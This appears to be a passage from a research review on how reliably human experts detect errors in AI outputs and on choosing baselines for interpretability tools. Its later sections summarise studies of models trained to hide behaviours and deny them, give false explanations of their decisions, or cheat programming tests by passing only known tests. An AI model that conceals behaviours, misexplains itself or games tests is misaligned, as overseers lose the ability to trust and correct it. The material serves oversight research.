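In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and whether the pace suits the intended student. Twelve people from universities in Taiwan, all with at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience, first scored 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own scores.

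Dong and colleagues planted errors by altering some of the AI's scores by at least two points. After they removed cases that raters couldn't have verified from the video, 26 planted errors remained. They warned raters that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors. They counted an error as caught if the rater's agreement was 1 or 2.

The raters caught 44% of the planted errors, with false alarms on 10% of the scores that Dong and colleagues considered correct. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. Larger errors were easier to catch:

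| Size of the planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Two points | 29% |
| Three points | 41% |
| Four points | 55% |

Raters let through 45% of four-point errors, even though these are the largest possible on this scale and turn the best score into the worst or vice versa.

A detection rate of 44% with 10% false alarms corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so the raters discriminated moderately well but leaned strongly towards accepting the AI's score. From these values, the equal-width model predicts an area under the ROC curve of 0.79. Dong and colleagues measured 0.77 from the full range of agreement ratings, so the model describes these raters quite well.

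The list of errors depends on a single researcher's judgment of the right scores, made after reading both the raters' scores and the AI's comments. Dong and colleagues recalculated the area using four alternative sets of right scores, based only on the raters' original scores, and it barely changed. But the raters disagreed a good deal with each other before they saw the AI (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the 56% may have been differences of opinion rather than misses.

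The raters revised only 21% of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude, correctly, that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. But this is weak evidence that people fail to act on errors they notice. These raters had already scored the video themselves, so a rater who spotted a wrong AI score could respond correctly by leaving her own score alone.

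They probably also found the errors easier to notice because they had already formed their own answers. A doctor who opens a finished discharge letter usually hasn't formed one beforehand.

The 12 raters knew about teaching but not necessarily about the subject of each video. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, put DNA replication at the wrong stage. In the first round, all 12 had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI pointed out the mistake.

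### Doctors who edit AI drafts

The study closest to the hospital example is *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), from Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system, then took an hour's break and edited a language model's drafts for the same patients. They spent a median of 32 seconds editing each draft, compared with 69.5 seconds writing a note from scratch.

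An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication. The model had recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in.

Five out of six is 83%, but with so few judgments the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%, and it applies only to this one error. A treatment that never happened is also fairly easy to notice for a doctor who wrote up the same patient about an hour earlier. Still, this is one of the few cases where domain experts reviewed a natural error that was rare in the material, as errors often are at work.

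The drafts also left out something relevant in six cases. Song and colleagues found that 21 of the 36 notes the doctors had written by hand for those patients omitted the same item. They take this as a sign that the items weren't very important, but it could also mean that the doctors and the model overlook the same things. The comparison doesn't show how many doctors restored the missing items when they edited the drafts, so it gives no detection rate for omissions.

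Editing may also have done some harm. Three other emergency physicians, who didn't know which notes had been edited, rated the unedited drafts higher than the edited versions for correctness (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5) and for completeness. The differences are small, but they suggest that the editing doctors sometimes removed or changed correct information. Counting only the errors those doctors caught would miss this.

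Primary care doctors did much worse in a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), who had them review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Epocrates, a medical information service, reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with an error adequately. If those 13 to 15 were about two thirds of the group, the simulation included around 20 doctors.

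Together these figures suggest that in roughly a quarter of cases, the doctor edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked the content. Yet 75% of participants considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced mental workload.

It is unclear why one group of doctors caught 83% and another about 33%. The emergency physicians had just handled the same cases, and their rate is based on a single error. Neither summary of the simulation includes a false alarm rate or a time limit.

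*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This appears far better than catching one error in three, perhaps because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's errors usually read well. According to the same paper, omissions may be particularly difficult to notice because the reader has to recognise what isn't there.

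### Radiologists who proofread reports

Radiologists write a report on each scan, usually listing their findings and then a short conclusion called the impression. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 radiologists find errors in these reports. People wrote the reports and the researchers planted the errors, so the study tests qualified reviewers, but not on a language model's mistakes.

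The test set had 100 Chinese emergency reports, and half of them contained errors, 64 in total. In one kind of error, the findings describe the left hand but the impression describes the right. Other kinds included a missing "no" before "fracture", a tumour measured in millimetres instead of centimetres, and a wrong Chinese character that sounds like the correct one. The radiologists read the reports on an online survey platform.

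| Experience | Errors caught by each of four readers, out of 64 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 46, 47, 54, 60 | 81% |
| Attending radiologists | 42, 44, 44, 45 | 68% |
| Residents, still in training | 23, 26, 33, 34 | 45% |

The 12 readers each raised between two and eight false alarms. Shen and colleagues report this as a rate of 2% to 8%, dividing by all 100 reports. If every false alarm fell on one of the 50 error-free reports, the false alarm rate as defined earlier would be up to twice as high. The seniors' higher detection rates didn't come from flagging more. The senior who caught 60 errors raised only two false alarms.

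Experience helped radiologists catch some kinds of error but not others. Among the six radiologists for whom the comparison is clearest, the two seniors caught 83% and 78% of the left-right confusions, while the two residents caught 39% and 28%. The seniors caught 64% and 57% of the spelling errors, and the residents 64% and 50%. A test made up mostly of spelling errors would therefore have shown little benefit from training.

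The radiologists worked in two groups of six, each with two readers from every experience level. One group caught 59% of the errors and the other 70%. Shen and colleagues compared the better group with a version of their AI model that had first seen six example reports, five of them with errors. If the radiologists in that group also saw the examples, they had a hint about what to look for, much like the scientists with the checklist. With so few readers, the gap could also be due to chance.

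Error detection rates vary widely across the earlier studies that Shen and colleagues cite. In one, senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors in general radiology reports. In another, readers found between 33% and 69% of the factual errors in reports on head scans.

### Journal reviewers

Medical journals have run similar tests on peer reviewers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) and Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted errors in manuscripts, and reviewers missed most of these errors on average. The trials are a useful precedent for measuring how often experts catch errors unaided, because the reviewers were qualified and worked in their usual way.

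Peer reviewers' error detection rates don't transfer easily to AI oversight, because people wrote the papers and a reviewer's job differs from that of someone checking AI output. A reviewer advises an editor on whether to publish, so if she finds two fatal flaws early in a paper, she has little reason to list six more, and a scorer would count those six as misses. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted discharge letter has to find every dangerous error in it.

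There is still little evidence comparing peer reviewers with language models. Lee, Lee and Yoo (2025), in *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*, describe a test in which GPT-4 found seven of 13 errors that researchers had planted in papers. They call this comparable to human reviewers but give no figure for human reviewers. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

### Why the rates have no useful average

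The table sets out the main results. For the models in the RLHF study, it gives the rates after training.

| Study | Reviewers | Tools and time | Errors | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 35 Upwork freelancers | The passage; 3 minutes | Natural | 35% and 30% | Not reported |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | 10 students | Running the code; 10 minutes | Natural | 52% | Not reported |
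| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, mostly intermediate | Running the code, asking the agent; own pace | Planted | 39% | Not reported |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | The video and their own earlier scores; no limit stated | Planted | 44% | 10% |
| Biro and colleagues, as summarised by PcMED Project | Primary care doctors | Simulated message system; no limit stated | Errors in AI drafts | About 33% | Not reported |
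| Song and colleagues | 6 emergency physicians | Simulated patient record; median of 32 seconds | One natural error | 5 of 6 | Not reported |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | The report; no limit stated | Planted in human-written reports | 36% to 94% | 2 to 8 per 100 reports |

An average of the "Caught" column would combine rates that count different things. To catch an error, students in the RLHF study only had to reject a program, programmers working with the agent had to repair one, teaching raters had to express disagreement, and emergency physicians had to remove a false statement from a note. Such differences alone can change a rate by tens of percentage points, as the example of one programmer with five possible rates showed.

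The choice of errors matters at least as much. Participants in the coding study fixed one silent defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. That 67-point difference is larger than the difference between almost any two studies in the table.

Weighting the studies wouldn't solve this. If each study counted equally, six judgments about one splint would matter as much as 768 judgments in radiology. Weighting by number of judgments would produce an average that mostly describes how well radiologists proofread reports for left-right confusions and spelling errors. The studies also differed widely in how common errors were, since half the radiology reports contained one, while 50 discharge drafts contained a single fabrication. Only the teaching and radiology studies report false alarms.

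The clearest domain experts were the emergency physicians, the primary care doctors and the senior and attending radiologists. The residents were qualified doctors still training in the specialty. The teaching raters were experienced in teaching but not always in biology or physics. Only a few of the programmers were advanced, and the students were still learning. Domain expertise hardly applies to the reading questions, since the passage contained all the information and the reviewers were limited by time.

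None of these studies combines domain experts, a good number of naturally occurring language model errors, normal working tools and a measured false alarm rate. *FindTheFlaws*, which used clinicians, comes closer to meeting the first two criteria, but only for unusually hard exam questions. For discharge letters, the published evidence consists of two errors, one involving a splint and the other a dressing.

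## What makes the same expert catch more or fewer errors?

The studies above used different people, but a single expert's detection rate also depends on her working conditions. She will probably catch more errors if she has ten minutes per letter instead of one, or if she expects to find errors. Researchers often choose these conditions for convenience, so an unaided baseline can be too high or too low even when the reviewers are well chosen.

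### Time to check

A simple model of how detection depends on time comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. If someone searches steadily and gets no better idea of where to look, the chance that she has found an error after t minutes is

Detection = 1 − exp(−t / k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If k is 5 minutes, she has a 63% chance of finding the error after 5 minutes, 86% after 10 and 95% after 15. Every further five minutes catches 63% of whatever remains, so the gains keep shrinking.

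A time limit also affects how useful a tool appears. Suppose an interpretability tool cuts k from 5 minutes to 2.5 by pointing doctors to suspicious passages.

| Time per letter | Caught unaided | Caught with the tool | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18% | 33% | 15 points |
| 5 minutes | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| 15 minutes | 95% | Nearly 100% | 5 points |

The tool is equally good in every row, but a study that gave doctors 15 minutes would make it look nearly worthless. Letting reviewers take as long as they normally do is safest. The emergency physicians in Seoul spent a median of 32 seconds on each draft, so we would learn little about their normal work from a study that gave them ten minutes.

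Real curves probably flatten out below 100%, because a doctor who has never heard of a drug interaction won't catch an error about it however long she reads. Experts also tend to catch obvious errors first, so the real curve is likely to rise faster than the formula's at the start and more slowly later.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, used Koopman's curve to work out how long a sensible reviewer should spend on a draft. She weighs her own minutes against the time it takes to deal with an error that gets through. If q is the share of drafts with an error, the best checking time is

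t = k × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = k / (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing a caught one)

and she shouldn't check at all if q is below q₀. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, a missed error costs 600 minutes and a caught one costs 10, so q₀ is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. The table shows what follows for models with different error rates.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts sent out with an error |
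|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |

Lijo concludes that, until a model is good enough to use unchecked, improving it makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. The reviewer's detection rate falls steeply as the model improves, even though she uses her time as well as she can. So a lower detection rate with a newer model doesn't prove that reviewers have become careless or that the errors are harder to spot.

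This simplified model assumes that each draft has at most one error, that the reviewer raises no false alarms, and that the reviewer knows how often the drafts are wrong. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer is wrong about that rate, using AI reviewers instead of people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures on three companies, and could look up any figure in the companies' official filings. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours.

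Lijo planted a wrong figure in 12 of 40 briefs. When he told the AI reviewer the true error rate of 30%, it caught all 12. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed nine of the 12 (22.5% of all briefs). Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure, so the misses came entirely from checking less. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

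This AI reviewer was acting on the costs given in its instructions, and a person might respond less sharply. But researchers routinely tell human reviewers how good a model is, so they need to consider how that will affect how much the reviewers check.

### Rare errors

Reviewers also learn from experience how often to expect an error. Psychologists have studied this mainly with pictures. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people miss a target more often when it is rare. Researchers now call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

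*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 40% to 60% of the images contained a target with searches in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things, d′, showed no reliable change. People also give up sooner when targets are rare, and look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

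Training doesn't seem to stop professionals from missing more targets when targets are rare. In North American breast cancer screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in normal work than in the session.

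The effect may be smaller for people reviewing AI output. Caruso and colleagues found bigger shifts in smaller studies, which may mean that some studies with weak results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. A doctor who approves a discharge letter rarely gets such feedback, and in some experiments the effect disappeared without it. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Reading a letter sentence by sentence also differs from scanning a picture, so we can't infer the size of the effect for text from the results for images.

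Even a moderate shift would matter, though, because in many test sets half the items contain an error. Suppose a doctor has a d′ of 1.5. In a test where half the letters contain an error, she uses a neutral criterion, catches 77% of the faulty letters and wrongly flags 23% of the correct ones. On the ward, where errors are rare, she is more reluctant to flag anything. Her criterion rises to 0.75, and she catches 50% of the faulty letters and wrongly flags 7% of the correct ones. The test overstated her detection rate on the ward by 27 percentage points, even though her ability to tell faulty letters from correct ones hasn't changed.

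Researchers could deal with this as Evans and colleagues did, by adding known cases to normal work very slowly, but that takes months. A cheaper method uses the fact that correct letters are plentiful on the ward. Researchers can measure d′ in a test with many errors, and the false alarm rate F in normal work, where someone only has to check the letters that the doctor flags. Under the equal-width model, her detection rate at work is then

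H = Φ(d′ + z(F))

which gives 50% for this doctor. The estimate will be too high if she also reads less thoroughly at work, because her d′ there would be lower than in the test.

### Knowing about planted errors

Participants in the study of silent coding defects fixed more of them after seeing their results halfway through, and one suspected a trap. A doctor who knows that a pharmacist has altered some of the letters will presumably read more suspiciously too, so she will catch a larger share of errors than she would at work, and probably raise more false alarms.

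Planted errors may help reviewers even if nobody tells them what to look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. In one version, the researchers added 50 extra displays with feedback. All 50 contained a T for one group of students, but only half did for the other. Both groups then improved by a similar amount at finding Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

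In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the extra displays contained it. Planted dose errors might therefore make doctors better at noticing wrong doses without helping them notice a missing allergy. Airports already add fictitious threats to X-ray images to train and monitor their screeners. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several remedies in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms.

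A study can limit this bias by planting only a few errors of many kinds and giving no feedback until the end. Researchers should also ask reviewers afterwards whether they suspected that someone had planted errors.

### Believing that the model is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. Most participants were lay people, and the questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban.

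In one study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers. They gave their own estimate, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model. Afterwards, they were right 73% of the time if they had read both arguments and 69% if they hadn't. The model's initial answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting all of them. Reading both arguments seemed to help on the questions the model got wrong.

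The other study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions each. For each question, they gave an estimate before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research, but these didn't help, as that half scored 73% and the other half scored 74%.

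When GPT-4 was wrong, participants still became more confident in its answer after doing research. One explained that they found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

But some of the increase could be reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time. If the research turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to 81%. Even an unbiased reviewer would grow more confident in any wrong answer that her research failed to expose. Participants did move towards wrong answers less than towards right ones, so their research helped somewhat. Still, more time didn't reliably lead them to reject wrong answers, whether because of bias or weak research.

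Reviewers will tend to catch fewer errors if they are told that the model is usually right, and more if they are told that it is usually wrong. Researchers measuring a baseline should give reviewers the information they would have at work, word it the same way for every group, and publish the wording. They can also ask reviewers what share of the outputs they expect to be wrong.

### Seeing the model's answer first

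Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the 48 questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people in the main study, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so the wider spread may be chance. But it would also be expected if seeing the model's answer moves everyone's score towards the model's own 75%, helping weak reviewers and holding back strong ones.

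If experts respond in the same way, they will catch more errors when they work out their own answer before reading the model's. A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis first has something to compare the model's with, as the teaching raters did. Most reviewers start with a finished draft, so a study that asks them for an independent answer first probably overstates how many errors they catch in practice. Asking for one may improve oversight, but researchers should test it as a separate condition.

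### Specialty and private knowledge

A reviewer who already knows the right answer can reject a wrong one without examining the model's reasoning. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, argues that this helps explain the encouraging results of the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people working with a model did better than the people or the model alone.

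Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for MMLU, a set of exam questions. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. The researchers suggest that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

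This strategy can produce a high score. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 45 are right. She scores 75%, close to the 75.4% in the 2022 experiment, without evaluating any of the model's answers. If the model correctly answers every question she can answer, her score is no higher than the model's own.

The transcripts don't prove that this happened. People probably send more messages about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. The pattern was also absent from the reading questions, where participants couldn't have known the answers beforehand. Still, private knowledge could plausibly explain at least part of the gain on MMLU.

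A detection rate also depends on how well the reviewer's specialty matches the material. A cardiologist may catch a wrong heart drug immediately but miss an equally serious error in a skin treatment. Senior radiologists caught far more left-right confusions than residents did, but hardly more spelling errors. Giving experts material from outside their specialty makes the baseline too low, which leaves more room for a tool to look useful. Researchers should assign outputs to reviewers as they would be assigned at work, ask reviewers how familiar they are with each topic, and report separate rates for familiar and unfamiliar material.

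### Pay, stakes and fatigue

Experts may take less care in a study than at work, so the baseline may be too low. A doctor who misses an overdose at work may harm a patient, while in a study she loses at most a bonus. But participants also know that researchers are watching them, which may make them catch more errors. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people during a visual search made them find more targets overall.

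Bonuses have had mixed results. In the study of British freelancers, a later group could earn an extra $15 for each of 45 correct answers, on top of $17.50 per question. Participants who weren't given the guiding questions scored 74% with or without this bonus, although the instructions changed at the same time. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding targets unequally helped people detect rare ones, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

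How reviewers are paid can also shift their criterion for flagging an error. If they earn money for each error they catch and lose nothing for false alarms, their best strategy is to flag nearly everything. A better rule penalises missed errors and false alarms roughly in proportion to how much each matters at work.

Fatigue is harder to assess because there is little direct evidence from people reviewing model output, and UK AISI lists sustained attention as a topic for research. In older vigilance experiments, people detected rare signals less often as time passed, but the signals appeared only briefly, whereas a letter stays on the screen until the doctor moves on. A detection rate measured over half an hour with fresh reviewers will probably be too high for someone who reviews letters all day. Practice can hide the effect of fatigue, since reviewers may get better at the task as they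 tire. Researchers can put the outputs in a different random order for each reviewer and compare early detection rates with late ones.

### Conditions to report

Few studies can match normal work in every respect. The table lists what readers need to know to judge whether a baseline applies to them.

| Condition | Example of a problem | Likely effect on the baseline | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
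| Time | Ten minutes for a one-minute job | Too high | Any limit, and the median time spent |
| Prevalence | Errors in half the outputs | Too high | The share with errors, and whether reviewers got feedback |
| Beliefs about the model | Reviewers hear that it is usually right | Too low if it is often wrong in their work | The exact wording, and the error rate that reviewers expected |
| Planted errors | Reviewers know or suspect | Too high | What researchers told them, and how many suspected |
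| Order | Reviewers answer before seeing the model's output | Probably too high | When they first saw the output |
| Specialty | Material from another field | Too low | Each reviewer's field, and rates by familiarity |
| Pay and stakes | Bonuses only for catching errors | Too high, with more false alarms | The payment rule, and any filming |
| Fatigue | One short session | Probably too high | Session length, and early and late rates |

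## What should an interpretability tool be compared with?

After setting the time limit, the mix of errors and the instructions, researchers have to decide what to give reviewers who don't get the interpretability tool. That choice can determine whether the tool looks useful.

In the hospital example, doctors caught 35 of 100 errors unaided, 60 with an interpretability tool and 65 with a written critique from a second model. The table adds other conditions, again with made-up numbers. The batch has 2,000 letters, 100 with one error each, and every kind of review wrongly flags 95 correct letters.

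| Condition | Errors caught | What a comparison with the tool shows |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every letter unread | 0 | Whether review with the tool is better than no review |
| Doctors read the letter and nothing else | 25 | How much the tool adds to the text |
| Doctors with normal working tools | 35 | Whether the tool helps doctors as they work now |
| Normal tools and a sham display | 42 | Whether the content of the warnings matters |
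| Normal tools and a black-box critic | 65 | Whether access to the model's internals adds anything |
| The tool's warnings, with no doctor | 50 | Whether the doctors add anything |

Doctors catch 60 errors with the tool. That is 35 more than they catch from the text alone, 25 more than in normal work, 18 more than with a sham display and five fewer than with a critic. A paper could honestly report any of these differences as the tool's uplift.

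### The case for and against each baseline

The unassisted detection rate is the share of errors doctors catch with their normal working tools, here the patient's record and a drug reference. It is the natural baseline for a hospital because it reflects current practice. But comparing a tool with this baseline doesn't show why the tool helped. Almost any second opinion might help a tired doctor, so catching 25 more errors doesn't prove that reading the model's activations was necessary.

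What counts as "normal" also changes over time. Many programmers now check code with an AI agent, as participants in the study of silent coding defects could. A group barred from using one gives a proper unassisted rate, but its members may be working in a way that nobody does anymore.

Comparing a tool with a black-box critic, such as CriticGPT, shows whether access to the model's internals helped. A hospital can use such a critic even if the model's developer keeps the weights secret, so there is little reason to use an interpretability tool that catches errors no better. But researchers can make this baseline as easy to beat as they like. If they spend a year on their probe and an afternoon on the critic's instructions, the probe will probably do better. The critic should be a current model developed with similar effort, and its critiques should take reviewers about as long to read as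 the tool's output.

A group helped by a critic cannot replace the unaided group. Suppose doctors catch 58 errors alone, 50 with a critic whose long comments distract them, and 55 with an interpretability tool. They catch five more errors with the tool than with the critic, but three fewer than they catch alone. A study therefore needs the unaided group to test whether the tool helps at all, and the critic group to test whether that help had to come from inside the model.

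Reading only is easy to standardise, since everyone sees the same text. It suits questions about which errors people can detect from the text alone, but it is a poor baseline for a tool that people will use at work. The doctors catch 35 errors in normal work, ten of them by checking the record. A study without the record would credit the tool with any of those ten that it flags.

### Warnings in random places

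A sham display looks like the real tool but carries no useful information. Researchers could shuffle the real warnings among the letters, so that doctors see the same warnings but in the wrong places. Doctors might still catch more errors than usual because the warnings slow them down or remind them that the model makes mistakes.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Some saw a heatmap highlighting the words that had most influenced an AI's prediction. These heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points.

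Most of the benefit therefore appeared even when the highlights carried no information, and the confidence intervals (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10) overlap. Without the random heatmaps, readers would have credited all 10 points to the explanation. The participants were not experts in deception and the AI was not a language model writing answers, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for doctors. But it is large enough to justify including a sham group, especially when testing a tool whose warnings are vague.

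Sham warnings can also make doctors catch fewer errors, because doctors who check several false warnings may start to ignore all of them or have less time for the rest of the letter. If the sham group catches fewer errors than the unaided group, comparing the tool only with the sham overstates the tool's benefit, so researchers should include an unaided group too. They should use sham warnings only on past cases, because nobody should put random warnings on a letter that a patient will receive.

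### An AI auditor and 56 models

The most direct evidence that the choice of comparison changes how a tool is judged comes from tests that used AI agents in place of human reviewers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety, and not to admit it. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of discouraging confessions, which produced 56 models.

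The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any of the ten was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. A helper model wrote up to 100 varied text snippets, and the tool collected the audited model's continuations, which often revealed what the audited model had learned in training.

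Whether interpretability tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the audited model. The table gives the average change in success for five such tools, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change with interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Examples of evasive answers | +6.7 points |
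| Sample conversations | Examples of evasive answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Evasive answers as good examples, confessions as bad ones | −3.5 points |
| Sample conversations | Evasive answers as good examples, confessions as bad ones | −3.8 points |

Someone who tested only the first kind of model would have concluded that interpretability tools help. For one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 investigations with chat alone and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features with readable labels. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but in 15 with the best black-box tool.

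The black-box tools did best partly because of how Sheshadri and colleagues set them up. When the agent had to write its own snippets of text for the model to continue, it succeeded no more often than with chat, and in two thirds of those investigations it never used the option. With the same access to the audited model, a "black-box baseline" could therefore have been about 35% without the helper model or 58% with it, depending on how much work the researchers put into the tools.

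The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the interpretability tools. The agent could give the best black-box tools a hint about what to look for and run them again on new material. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle always returned the same results, from 50 fixed prompts. Some of the black-box advantage may therefore come from having more material, or more relevant material.

### Good evidence that the auditor didn't use

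Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which did well on their own often failed to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent sometimes ignored a useful tool, used it badly, or followed false leads. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

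The third reason was that the agent saw relevant evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

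A developer who measures only how often the right clue appears in a tool's output won't notice any of this. A doctor on a ward could likewise see a display correctly label a sentence "paediatric dosing" and still not realise that the dose is wrong for an adult.

The success rates also don't count false alarms. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and the agent was not penalised if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A tool that prompted it to guess more widely would therefore have looked helpful.

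### When the model explains itself

An interpretability tool may seem to reveal something hidden when asking the model would have revealed it too. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder, and its experiment was designed to control for it.

Researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false explanation based on other facts.

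Different versions of an AI agent saw the same ten decisions by a model and had to predict 90 more. One version got nothing else, another also got the model's explanations, and each of the others got the output of one interpretability tool. No people took part. The table shows how many of the 90 decisions each version predicted correctly.

| What the agent got | Truthful explanations | No trained explanations | False explanations |
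|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and the best interpretability tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

The best tool estimates how strongly each fact influenced the decision. With truthful models, it beat the ten decisions alone by 6.4 points, but the models' own explanations beat it by 2.4 points. With models that gave false explanations, the tool beat the explanations by 5.6 points. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so the 2.4-point difference could be chance.

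The case for interpretability tools is therefore strongest when the model's own account is false. This is a reason to include a black-box condition for both honest and deceptive outputs. A study limited to honest mistakes might miss a tool's main advantage, but testing only deceptive models might exaggerate how much a hospital would gain from it.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

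Greatest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the mutual information between the tool's output and the model's next decision, given everything the agent already has (the ten decisions, the explanation and the facts of the new case). It measures, in nats, how much the tool reveals about that decision that the agent couldn't have worked out otherwise. If I is zero, even a perfect reasoner gains nothing from the tool. A tool can therefore read activations accurately and still add nothing, if the agent could already work out what its output reveals about the decision.

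Most of the tools in the experiment added little or nothing. Their scores depended mainly on which fact the text mentioned, and hardly at all on whether the model had used it. A feature labelled "penicillin" is similarly unhelpful if it activates on every sentence about penicillin, because the doctor can already read the word.

In this comparison, no version of the agent got both the explanation and a tool's output. A hospital would want to know how well that combination works. Suppose doctors catch 65 errors with a critic and 60 with an interpretability tool. The tool is still worth having if they catch 80 with both, but the critic is enough if they catch only 65.

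### Behaviour that nobody planted

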